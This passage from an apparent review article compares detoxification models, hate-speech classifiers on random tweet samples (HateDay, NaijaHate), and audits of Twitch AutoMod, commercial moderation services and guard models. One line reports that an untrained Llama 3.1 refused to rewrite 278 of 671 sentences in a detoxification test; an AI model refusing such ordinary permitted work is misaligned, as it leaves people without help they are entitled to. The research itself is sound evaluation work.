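|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each dataset's own rewrites | 95.53 | 65.36 | 97.13 | 42.97 | 60.20 | 40.00 |
| ParaDetox model | 90.31 | 67.83 | 59.27 | 41.43 | 78.00 | 65.50 |
| YOPO | 82.27 | 62.56 | 51.44 | 39.25 | 72.80 | 62.89 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.38 | 54.70 | 95.04* | 46.08* | 94.20 | 55.63 |
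| Llama, fine-tuned | 86.14 | 65.36 | 64.49 | 44.47 | 86.40 | 68.73 |
| Llama, both stages | 95.98 | 69.61 | 71.02 | 51.34 | 89.00 | 72.65 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 90.31 | 66.94 | 64.49 | 40.57 | 83.20 | 65.60 |
| Qwen, both stages | 93.74 | 68.26 | 73.89 | 51.94 | 91.20 | 71.39 |

*In-domain for DetoxLLM.

The two-stage models had the highest J on all three sets, but every model trained on ParaDetox did much worse on the DetoxLLM set. The two-stage Llama model's STA fell from 95.98 to 71.02 and its J from 69.61 to 51.34. The ParaDetox model's STA fell further, from 90.31 to 59.27.

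On the Hugging Face set, the ParaDetox model's J fell only slightly, from 67.83 to 65.50. Its STA fell by 12 points, but similarity rose from 85.77 to 91.92 and fluency from 88.97 to 93.20, which made up for most of the loss. An unfamiliar dataset is therefore not enough by itself to lower J much.

Yu and colleagues credit GRPO with most of the improvement in generalisation. That fits the Qwen results, where the drop in J between ParaDetox and the DetoxLLM set shrank from 26 points with ordinary fine-tuning to 16 when GRPO was added. For Llama, the drop shrank only from 21 points to 18. GRPO mostly raised Llama's scores everywhere, including on ParaDetox.

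### Did links, usernames and emoji cause the drop?

Yu and colleagues say that their model performs poorly on text with noisy elements such as links, usernames and emoji, which the DetoxLLM set contains. Their evidence is the comparison between datasets, since they did not remove the noise from the same posts and run the model again.

The scores on the DetoxLLM set only partly fit that explanation. The two-stage Llama model scored 83.29 for similarity, compared with 82.39 on ParaDetox, and 88.25 for fluency, compared with 88.38. Only STA fell noticeably. If links and emoji had confused the model in general, it should also have produced more broken or irrelevant text. Instead, its rewrites were fluent and close to the original but kept more of the toxicity. Noise could still cause this by stopping a model from recognising an insult, as disguised spellings apparently did with the ParaDetox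 model, but it's less clear how a link or a handle would do so.

The DetoxLLM set also differs from ParaDetox in ways that have nothing to do with noise:

- It includes texts that have no civil version with the same meaning, which ParaDetox leaves out.
- Its texts can be several sentences long, whereas ParaDetox sentences have 5 to 20 tokens. A longer text may contain several insults, and one that survives is enough to make the rewrite toxic.
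- ChatGPT wrote some of its toxic texts.
- Its civil versions depart much further from the originals, with a similarity of 44.93 compared with 77.33 in ParaDetox.

The last difference suggests that many of these texts need more than a small edit, although ChatGPT may have rewritten more than it had to. Models trained on ParaDetox have mostly learned to make small edits. DetoxLLM, which learned to rewrite whole sentences, reached an STA of 95.04 on the same posts, with a similarity of only 49.41, so a model can remove the toxicity despite the noise. But DetoxLLM had also seen noisy text in training, so its success fits either explanation.

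It's unclear how much the platforms differ. Yu and colleagues don't say which of the ten sources their sample came from or how many of its posts contain a link, a handle or an emoji. If the sample came from DetoxLLM's training data, its text comes from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter, the same sources as ParaDetox.

Together with the HateCheck result, this makes the type of toxicity and the tendency to make small edits at least as good an explanation as noise. Yu and colleagues could test this directly, with little work, by replacing the links, handles and emoji in their DetoxLLM sample with placeholders and measuring how much of the 25-point loss in STA disappears. They could also add links and handles to ParaDetox test sentences, where the model does well, and check whether it starts to leave insults in.

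### Emoji in Chinese and mixed scripts in Hinglish

*Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives more specific evidence about emoji in Chinese. It introduces ToxiRewriteCN, a dataset of 1,556 toxic texts with civil rewrites that keep the writer's anger or frustration. A language model drafted the rewrites, and three native speakers corrected them. The team excluded hate speech and attacks on identity, which it considered unsuitable for rewriting.

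About half of the items are plain sentences, and most of the rest are dialogues. Only 49 items (3.15%) contain toxicity that depends on emoji. These come from an earlier dataset made by replacing parts of offensive sentences with emoji, so their emoji resemble the word swaps in HatemojiCheck more than the decorative emoji in ordinary posts.

Wang and colleagues tested 17 language models. They used a classifier to judge whether each rewrite was toxic, and they also measured the share of the labelled toxic words that each rewrite removed. The table gives both scores for six of the models, as percentages.

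| Model | Judged non-toxic, plain | Judged non-toxic, emoji | Toxic words removed, plain | Toxic words removed, emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5 | 77.6 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.6 | 75.5 | 99.5 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.6 | 75.5 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 93.0 | 59.2 | 97.8 | 92.2 |
| o1 | 90.5 | 36.7 | 96.3 | 87.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7 | 24.5 | 97.0 | 85.9 |

For all 17 models, the share of rewrites judged non-toxic was 17 to 61 percentage points lower on the emoji items than on the plain sentences. Each of the 49 items counts for about two points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain a drop in every model. The emoji items aren't versions of the plain sentences, so differences in content could explain part of the drop. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

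The drop looks much smaller on the second measure. DeepSeek-V3 removed every labelled toxic word from the emoji items, yet a quarter of its rewrites were still classified as toxic. Wang and colleagues think that models miss the deeper aggression in such sentences. They may be right, but the classifier could also be making mistakes, because it was trained on about 8,000 sentences, few of which can have contained toxic emoji. Results from a second classifier, which sorted the same rewrites into toxic, neutral and polite, give some support to this. The two classifiers' toxic shares were similar for GPT-4o's plain rewrites (3% and 6%) but differed more for its emoji rewrites (24% and 41%).

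Wang and colleagues also tested homophones, where the writer replaces an offensive word with one that sounds like it. These substitutions are closer to the irregular spelling found on other platforms. The test had only 39 items. GPT-4o's rewrites were judged non-toxic in 82% of them and QwQ-32B's in 41%.

The TextDetox 2025 shared task covered 15 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English usually written in the Latin alphabet. Two competing teams found that mixed language caused errors. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* examined 150 outputs in each language. In 6.7% of the Hinglish outputs, the model missed toxicity in texts with several toxic elements, probably because of mixed scripts and switches between languages. The team had removed every Hinglish pair containing Hindi script from the training data to reduce noise, which may have left the model less prepared for texts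 that mix scripts.

*ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an STA of 0.47 for Hinglish and 0.92 for English. The team suspects that its model had seen too little mixed language and slang. However, the model had learned Hinglish only from artificial pairs, made by inserting toxic words into template sentences, so poor training data could also explain the low Hinglish score. Neither team's error analysis covers links or handles, and the GemDetox team mentions emoji and disguised swear words only as problems for future work.

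### Whether the scores can be trusted on noisy text

All of these comparisons depend on scoring models that may misjudge noisy posts. Yu and colleagues measured STA with a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. They measured fluency with a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics publications labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. These sentences don't contain handles, links or emoji.

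A post like this invented one could cause problems: "@dana your stupid update ate my photos", followed by a link to a screenshot. Yu and colleagues' scorers rate STA and FL as either 0 or 1, and a 0 for either makes J zero.

| Rewrite (invented scores) | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "@dana your update deleted my photos", with the link | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| "Your update deleted my photos", without the link | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
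| Exact copy of the post | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The first rewrite is the most useful because Dana gets a notification and can see the screenshot. But if the fluency classifier marks the link as bad grammar, the rewrite's J is zero. Dropping the handle and link lowers similarity, since the embedding of the original reflects them, but it could still raise J. It could also raise or lower STA. If the toxicity classifier has learned to associate links with harmless comments, a rewrite that keeps the word "stupid" might pass as non-toxic with the link but fail without it.

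It's not known how often this happens. The two-stage Llama model had almost the same fluency score on the DetoxLLM set as on ParaDetox. The fluency classifier may tolerate noise, the model may have removed it, or the sample may have contained little of it.

There is better evidence that the toxicity scorer can miss disguised words. Khondaker and colleagues also generated 5,000 short sentences containing swear words with an added or replaced character. The same kind of scorer rated 93.3% of the ParaDetox model's rewrites of these sentences non-toxic, and a second classifier rated 84.9% non-toxic. Yet human readers found only two of the model's rewrites of the 15 handwritten texts acceptable. The two sets of texts differ, but the most likely explanation for such a large gap is that the scorers often missed disguised words the model left in.

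STA also depends on the scorer's training data. Khondaker and colleagues rescored the rewrites with their six classifiers. The one trained on Facebook and YouTube comments labelled 63% of the ParaDetox model's rewrites non-toxic. The one trained on Wikipedia comments gave the non-toxic label to every rewrite from all eleven models in the comparison, so it could not separate good rewriters from bad ones.

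Refusals can distort STA as well. Khondaker and colleagues' scorer counted refusals to rewrite a text as non-toxic, which is why the chat version of Llama 2 had an STA of 97.9. Yu and colleagues counted refusals as failures. In their test, Llama 3.1, without any training on the task, refused to rewrite 278 of 671 sentences and had an STA of 58.3. Its STA would have been close to 100 if they had counted refusals as non-toxic.

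J can also favour rewrites that change very little, which is another weakness. On the Hugging Face set, YOPO's rewrites had a similarity of 95.18 to the originals and a J of 62.89, compared with 40.00 for the dataset's own rewrites. Part of the reason is that the dataset's rewrites are poor, with only 60.20% classified as non-toxic by the scorer. But the problem is not limited to bad data. In the Russian results of *MultiParaDetox*, copying the toxic text unchanged gave a J of 0.247. A Llama model scored only 0.195, although almost 90% of its rewrites were non-toxic, because it had changed the meaning so much. The copies scored as high as they did because the toxicity scorer had classified 24% of the toxic originals as non-toxic.

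This matters for the results on the DetoxLLM set because Yu and colleagues don't report the STA of the unchanged posts. If the scorer rated a quarter of them harmless before any rewriting, as in Russian, then the 71.02 includes some posts that would have counted as successes without being rewritten. Reporting the score for unchanged copies of the noisy posts, as *SynthDetoxM* does for its own data, would show how much of each result comes from the rewriter.

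Researchers have started to use language models as judges instead. After the TextDetox 2025 competition, the organisers rescored the entries with a Llama model they had trained on human preferences. GemDetox dropped from first place to third, both in languages with human-written training pairs and in those without. Human rewrites came first in both groups. This model's scores may be closer to what people want, but its training data came from the previous year's competition, so its reliability on posts full of links, handles and emoji still needs a separate check against human ratings.

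## Classifiers tested on random samples of real posts

A platform needs a random sample of its own posts to estimate how many of its classifier's flags will be right and how much hate the classifier will miss. Curated datasets contain a much higher share of hate than real posts do, so their precision figures don't carry over, and they leave out hate that nobody thought to search for. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues used 134 keywords, some hateful and some just the names of groups, to build part of the training data for NaijaHate, their dataset of Nigerian tweets. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in that part contained none of the keywords, compared with 94% of the hateful tweets in a random sample of Nigerian tweets.

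The drawback of random sampling is the amount of labelling it requires. At a prevalence of 0.16%, annotators had to label 30,000 random tweets, with three people labelling each one, to find 49 hateful tweets. The keyword-based sample, which was one-third hateful, would have supplied as many from about 150 tweets. Even with 49 hateful tweets, estimates of recall are imprecise. If a classifier catches 60% of them, the margin of error on its recall is about plus or minus 14 percentage points.

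Platforms can label fewer posts by sampling suspicious ones more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes such a system, which also uses a language model to do the labelling. For example, a platform with 100,000 posts a day might label half of the 1,000 that its classifier scores highest and 1% of the rest. Each harmful post found in the first group then counts as two, and each one found in the second counts as 100. The estimated number of harmful posts is right on average, but it jumps by 100 with each harmful post sampled from the lower-scoring group. Those posts matter most for measuring recall, so it's hard to avoid labelling a lot of text.

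### HateDay

HateDay is the broadest test of this kind. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from 21 September 2022, the day that Pfeffer and colleagues had recorded, taking 20,000 for each of twelve groups. Eight groups are languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish), and four are countries where people mainly tweeted in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, and each group contained between 31 and 430 hateful tweets.

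The researchers ran publicly available classifiers on these tweets, on existing academic datasets and on functional tests such as HateCheck. Mean average precision was 87.2% on the functional tests, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Performance was worst for non-European languages. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, gives figures for each language. It enlarged the random samples to 30,000 tweets per group and counted as hateful only what Twitter's policy at the time prohibited. By that standard, the prevalence of hate speech averaged 0.29% across the eight languages. The table shows the best average precision that any scoring classifier reached in each language, next to that of random guessing.

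| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Random guessing | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21% |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11% |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 8% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2% |

There were so few hateful tweets that the order of neighbouring rows means little. The Turkish result is harder to dismiss, because the best classifier did only four times better than chance even though hate was more common in Turkish than in any other language except French, which should have made a high score easier to reach. The English score is surprisingly low, given that English has the most training data, though the best result on tweets from India was 28%.

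Perspective was the best classifier in all eight languages and in every country except the United States. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had also found it ahead of most academic models, and suggest that it may handle unfamiliar text better because its model works from characters instead of a fixed list of word pieces. But Jigsaw hasn't published Perspective's training data, and better data could equally explain the lead. Perspective also had few competitors. The 2026 study tested up to five of the most downloaded classifiers for each language as of August 2024, and found only one each for Indonesian, Portuguese and Turkish.

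### What the classifiers got wrong

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues looked for the sources of false alarms by reading the non-hateful tweets among the 0.5% that each classifier scored highest. The largest source was offensive tweets that attacked no protected group, which made up 38% of those top-scoring tweets on average across languages. Swearing at a referee involves much of the same vocabulary as swearing at an ethnic group, and it is much more common on a random day.

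Classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate without endorsing it. A post such as "A man on the bus told my mother to go back to her own country" describes abuse, and removing it silences the person reporting the abuse. Other false alarms came from replies that nobody could judge without the earlier message, as discussed under tokenisation.

The remaining problem is that the groups academic datasets emphasise are often not the ones that a platform's users attack most. The 2026 study quotes violent tweets that threaten Tutsis and Greeks, and a classifier trained mainly on American posts might have had very few examples of either. This mismatch causes missed hate more than false alarms, so reviewing the highest-scoring tweets would not reveal it.

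### NaijaHate

HateDay tests classifiers as their developers released them. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues also trained their own, so we can see what improves performance. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from users with a profile location in Nigeria and recruited four annotators, one from each of the country's four largest ethnic groups. They used about 4,000 labelled tweets for training.

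They then tested each classifier on three sets. The holdout set contained tweets set aside from the training data. The top-scored set contained 1,965 tweets that ten of the classifiers had rated highly, and half of these tweets were hateful. The third set was the random sample. The table gives average precision for hate, in percent.

| Language model | Training data for the task | Holdout | Top-scored | Random |
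|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | – | 60.3 | 3.1 |
| Perspective | Jigsaw's own | – | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| XLM-T | HateXplain | 84.2* | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| XLM-T | NaijaHate | 79.0 | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| XLM-R | NaijaHate | 76.7 | 83.6 | 22.1 |
| DeBERTaV3 | NaijaHate | 82.3 | 85.3 | 29.7 |
| BERTweet | NaijaHate | 83.6 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| NaijaXLM-T, 198 million tweets | NaijaHate | 83.0 | 90.2 | 33.1 |
| NaijaXLM-T, 2.2 billion tweets | NaijaHate | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |

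*On HateXplain's own holdout set.

The best classifiers reached 34% on the random sample, with a margin of error of more than four points. Perspective scored 4.3%, close to the 5% it scored on the Nigerian tweets in the 2026 study. That study used a separate sample and different annotators, so the low score is probably not a fluke.

Scores depended heavily on both the training data for the task and the model's pretraining text. XLM-T trained on HateXplain's American posts did barely better than guessing, even on the top-scored set, where guessing would score about 50%. The same model trained on NaijaHate scored 84.5% on that set. A version trained on Nigerian data that covered only hate against Fulani herdsmen scored 3.3% on the random sample, partly because it missed other kinds of hate, such as misogyny.

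The effect of earlier training is clearest in three related models. XLM-R was trained on general text in many languages. XLM-T is XLM-R trained further on 198 million tweets in many languages, and the smaller NaijaXLM-T is XLM-R trained further on 198 million Nigerian tweets. On the random sample, the multilingual tweets raised the score by only 0.4 points, while the Nigerian tweets raised it by 11 points. BERTweet did as well as NaijaXLM-T even though it wasn't built for Nigeria, presumably because most Nigerian tweets are in English, like its own training text. Models trained specifically on toxic posts did badly, with HateBERT scoring 7.6%.

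Variety in the training tweets also mattered. Only 1,607 came from the keyword-based sample. To find the rest, the researchers trained a classifier on those and ran it on 100 million unlabelled tweets. They labelled 100 tweets from the top tenth of its scores, added them to the training data and repeated the process 25 times. Of the hateful tweets found this way, 72.5% contained none of the original keywords. When the researchers cut both samples to the same size and the same share of hate, classifiers trained on the more varied sample consistently did better on random tweets.

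### Automatic removal and human review

The best NaijaHate classifier had no threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%, and its highest F1 was 0.395. A platform that used it to remove posts automatically would either miss most of the hate or make mostly mistaken removals. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from HateDay.

Classifiers are still useful for choosing which posts moderators review. On Nigerian Twitter, moderators who reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would see 60% of the hateful ones. The top 1% was about 9,200 tweets a day in 2023, which a small team could manage. Reviewing ten times as many tweets would raise recall only to 76%. The remaining quarter of hateful tweets had scores so similar to those of ordinary tweets that moderators would have to read most of the platform to find them.

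Larger platforms face the same trade-off with far more posts. In the 2026 study's simulation, the number of tweets that moderators can check in a day is

$$N = \frac{M\,r\,h}{k}$$

where M is the number of moderators, r the number of tweets each reads per hour, h the hours in a shift and k the number of people who check each tweet. With the study's values of 100 tweets per hour, eight hours and three checks, one moderator accounts for about 267 tweets a day. Half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The eight languages together produced roughly 98 million original tweets that day, so finding half the hate would take about 12,000 moderators.

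The simulation gets better results when it also takes early engagement into account. Ten minutes after posting, two thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares, and the 11% with the most accounted for 80% of all engagement with hateful tweets. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues therefore multiply each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement, and send the highest-scoring tweets to moderators. Preventing 80% of engagement with hate across all eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, while finding 80% of the hateful tweets would cost 16.6%. For English alone, the figures are 1.3% and 8.2%.

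These estimates assume that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read and act before many others see it. The first assumption seems optimistic, given how often annotators disagreed. Among 423 hateful tweets that the study sorted by annotator agreement, all three annotators had chosen "hateful" for only 103, and just one had chosen it for 169. Those 169 were labelled hateful only after discussion or a check by the lead researcher. Real moderators would probably let many of them through, and counting them fully against a classifier seems a little harsh. Perspective, which produced the ranking, is also about to close, so a platform would need a replacement that ranks tweets at least as well.

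The only recent language model tested on this data is OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which the 2026 study gave a definition of hate speech and no training examples. It caught a large share of the hate, but only at very low precision. Because it answered yes or no instead of giving a score, it couldn't rank tweets for review, and its average precision can't be compared with Perspective's. Asking it for a score, or giving it Twitter's full policy, might have helped. The newest language model with published results on NaijaHate is GPT-3.5, which is far too old to indicate how current models would perform.

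### How much of the gap is due to rarity

Average precision, like precision, falls as hate becomes rarer, so the drop from 83% to 34% on NaijaHate doesn't by itself show a loss of skill. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues name rarity as a possible reason for the drop but don't calculate its effect.

Their figures for human review give a rough estimate of the false positive rate. If moderators review 300 of the 30,000 random tweets and find 60% of the 49 hateful ones, about 29 of the reviewed tweets are hateful and the other 271 are false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.9%. The last column of the table shows what the precision would be with the same recall and false positive rate if 28% of tweets were hateful, as in the training data and therefore roughly in the holdout set.

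| Tweets reviewed | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 0.16% | Precision at 28% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 0.9% | 10% | 96% |
| 10% | 76% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 75% |

If precision only falls as recall rises, these two points put average precision at 28% prevalence between 76% and 93%. The actual score on the holdout set was 83%, so the rarity of hateful tweets could by itself account for the entire drop. With only 49 hateful tweets, this estimate is rough, and other effects may have cancelled each other out. The hate in the random sample was more varied, which should make it harder to find, but many of the harmless tweets were probably easier to dismiss than those in a keyword-based sample.

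The HateDay averages need the same caution. About 69% of the examples in HateCheck are hateful, so random guessing would get an average precision of about 69% there, and the classifiers' 87.2% on functional tests is less impressive than it looks. The baselines for random guessing also differ between the academic datasets, where the classifiers averaged 40%, and random tweets, where they averaged 9.4%. The gap between these scores is therefore a poor measure of how badly the classifiers cope with unfamiliar posts, though a platform still has to work with whatever precision it gets.

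Comparisons on the same tweets are more informative because the prevalence of hate is then fixed. XLM-T's sharp drop in performance when trained on HateXplain is a failure to generalise. Perspective's poor performance on Turkish very likely is too, because it did much better in languages where hate was rarer.

### What the random samples show about platform noise

Neither study measured the effect of links, handles or emoji. The closest evidence is the comparison between XLM-R, XLM-T and NaijaXLM-T, which suggests that handles and emoji don't explain XLM-R's weaker results. Multilingual tweets contain as many of them as Nigerian tweets do, yet further training on multilingual tweets hardly helped. XLM-R seems to have lacked exposure to how Nigerians write and what they write about. The comparison doesn't test the effect of links, because the researchers removed them from the text used for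 this further training.

Noise could still have lowered the scores in the 2026 study, which applied only each model's standard tokenisation to the raw tweets. One of the English classifiers is based on BERTweet, which is designed for text with placeholders, so raw links and handles may have lowered its score. However, the study sampled only original tweets, which lack the retweet markers that caused classifier errors in earlier experiments.

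These samples are already labelled, so rerunning the classifiers with the links, handles and emoji replaced would settle much of this. The public versions of the data make that harder. NaijaHate's version has a placeholder for every handle. The 2026 study released tweet IDs instead of text, so researchers have to retrieve the original wording from the platform, where some of the tweets are no longer available.

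## Audits of deployed moderation services and guard models

Outsiders usually can't inspect the models that platforms and moderation companies run, but they can often send text to them. In a black-box audit, researchers send labelled texts to a working service and compare its decisions with the labels. The results reflect the whole system, including any text cleaning, the model, lists of banned words and the decision threshold.

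An audit gives good evidence of how the whole system behaves on the texts tested, but little evidence of why it fails. If a service misses an insult followed by a link, the tokeniser, the model or the threshold could be responsible, and the auditors see the same outcome in each case. Changing one word and sending the text again can show whether that word affects the result, but not which part of the system or which training data is responsible.

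### Twitch's AutoMod

AutoMod, a tool on the live-streaming platform Twitch, uses machine learning to hold back some messages in viewers' fast-moving chat until a moderator approves them. Streamers choose which kinds of content it catches and how strictly. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, partly because they could set up streams that nobody else would see.

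The researchers used three automated accounts at a time. One sent messages, the second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and the third received Twitch's notices about held messages, which include the reason. Some messages appeared in neither the chat nor the notices. Most of these contained particular slurs, so the researchers suspect that a platform-wide filter removed them before they reached AutoMod, and counted the missing messages as caught. Because Twitch kept banning the accounts, the team needed about 30 to finish. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they sent around 300,000 messages, drawn mainly from a pool of more than 107,000 comments. For the main test, they set all four of AutoMod's discrimination filters to maximum.

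| Dataset | Source of the texts | Hateful, caught | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | People trying to fool a classifier | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | The language model GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets from hate communities and their followers | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless texts at the same rate. AutoMod did almost as badly on ToxiGen's machine-written sentences as on real tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus, so platform noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the misses. ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus both consist largely of hate expressed without slurs.

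The SBIC labels only roughly fit this test. Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive, so the "harmless" posts include some that most annotators found offensive. Some of the offensive posts may also not attack any particular group, and the discrimination filters aren't meant to catch those. But AutoMod still missed most SBIC posts that did attack a group, as shown in the next table, which gives the share of hateful texts caught when only the matching filter was on.

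| Filter | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22.4% | 44.2% | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| Misogyny | 27.3% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 19.0% |
| Race, ethnicity or religion | 17.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| Sex, sexuality or gender | 32.0% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 17.5% |

The disability filter looks like the worst of the four in the last column, although it had the highest score on DynaHate. This is because 78% of the disability examples came from ToxiGen, where every filter did badly, compared with 29% of the misogyny examples.

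With all four filters on, AutoMod was best at catching hate against men, Black people and people with mental disabilities. On at least one dataset, though, it missed 98% of the hate against people with mental disabilities, so these rankings also depend on the source of the texts. The earlier filter explains part of the difference between groups. In a test without the race, ethnicity and religion filter, the earlier filter accounted for 37.4% of the recall on hate against Black people, but only 6.1% for Jewish people and 8.6% for Muslims. Shukla and colleagues attribute this to a list of banned words that covers anti-Black slurs better than other slurs.

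The clearest evidence that Twitch's AutoMod reacts to slurs comes from 110 hateful SBIC posts that it had missed, none of which contained a slur. When the researchers replaced the ordinary name of a group with a slur for the same group, AutoMod blocked all 110. It also missed many offensive words when their spelling was altered.

Sensitive words also caused false alarms. The researchers picked 20 sensitive words and phrases and had GPT-4o use them in educational or empowering sentences, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words when the intent is clearly empowering, but AutoMod still flagged 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its maximum. These are deliberately hard cases, so the 16% in the first table is a better guide to how AutoMod treats harmless messages in general.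 None of the test messages came from Twitch's own chat.

AutoMod doesn't seem to use the surrounding conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when the researchers sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. This is a weak test, because the harmless messages weren't replies to the hateful ones and gave AutoMod little context.

Shukla and colleagues also tested seven open language models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, as moderators. They gave the models Twitch's guidelines and 10,000 texts, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful texts, while AutoMod caught 24%. Judging from their F1 scores, the models also flagged about 19% to 37% of the harmless texts, compared with about 17% for AutoMod. At least two models caught roughly three times as much hate as AutoMod with only slightly more false alarms, so a stricter threshold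 can't be the only reason for AutoMod's low recall. However, the models may have seen these public datasets in training, and a chat filter has to decide almost instantly.

### Five commercial services

Smaller sites can pay for a moderation service or use a free one. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. The table gives the share of harmless texts the services flagged and the share of hateful texts they missed on three of the study's four datasets.

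| Service | Civil Comments, flagged | Civil Comments, missed | HateXplain, flagged | HateXplain, missed | SBIC, flagged | SBIC, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
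| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Each of the five services flagged at least 41% of the harmless HateXplain posts, which come from Twitter and Gab. Four of them did much better on news comments from Civil Comments, but this doesn't establish that noise in the social-media posts caused the errors. The researchers used only the Civil Comments texts on which all annotators agreed, which removes the difficult cases, and the two datasets also differ in their labels and topics.

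Some of the misses are due to thresholds. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences but flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.83, which means it ranked the sentences fairly well, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. A site using the same threshold would still have missed 75.4% of these hateful sentences.

To find out what the services react to, the researchers swapped group names in otherwise identical neutral sentences. They also used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a score by comparing versions of the text with different words left out. The services often relied on words such as "black", much as the academic classifiers in earlier sections did. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although only half were toxic.

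The services may have changed since 2024. *Lost in Moderation* found consistent results when it repeated two of its three experiments after about three months, but Microsoft, Amazon and Jigsaw did not disclose when they had last updated their models.

### Poly-Guard and platform rules

A guard model may also fail because a platform forbids something that the model's developer did not consider harmful. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services on a benchmark built from more than 150 published policies, including the rules of social platforms.

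The texts are synthetic. The researchers extracted more than 1,000 rules from the policies, then used language models with few safety restrictions to write texts that break them. For each unsafe text, they also generated a safe one on the same topic. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model recognises violations of platform rules, but not how the links, handles and emoji in real posts affect its performance.

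Its main results group platforms together, with online communities such as Reddit and Discord in one group and messaging and posting platforms such as Instagram and X in another. The table gives the share of unsafe texts that six of the systems missed and each system's F1 score out of 100.

| System | Reddit and Discord group, missed | Reddit and Discord group, F1 | Instagram and X group, missed | Instagram and X group, F1 |
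|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 11.7% | 74.3 | 14.9% | 76.0 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 13.3% | 70.5 | 18.4% | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 16.6% | 75.7 | 21.9% | 76.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 39.7% | 65.9 | 45.2% | 62.1 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 86.2% | 20.8 | 85.3% | 22.0 |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 89.3% | 16.6 | 87.3% | 20.2 |

If half the texts are unsafe, as the design suggests, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67. Llama Guard 4 scored slightly below that in both groups. The systems that missed the fewest unsafe texts also flagged many safe ones. The scores imply that WildGuard flagged roughly half of the safe texts in the Reddit and Discord group, and that GPT-4o flagged more than a third. The safe texts were designed to resemble the unsafe ones, so these rates should be lower on ordinary posts.

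The two commercial services could catch the harms they were designed to catch and still score low, because a service with a fixed list of harms will miss a text that breaks a rule outside that list. This is a case of concept shift. A platform that adopted such a service without checking its categories would have the same problem.

### Error rates published under the Digital Services Act

Platforms can measure their own errors on real posts, and the European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest ones publish the results. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the overall figures for automated moderation on eight platforms.

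Every platform in the table below reports a precision of at least 0.86, but recall ranges from 0.0015 to 0.987. The platforms also seem to have measured these figures on very different sets of posts. With accuracy a, precision p and recall r measured on a single set, the share of harmful posts in that set has to be

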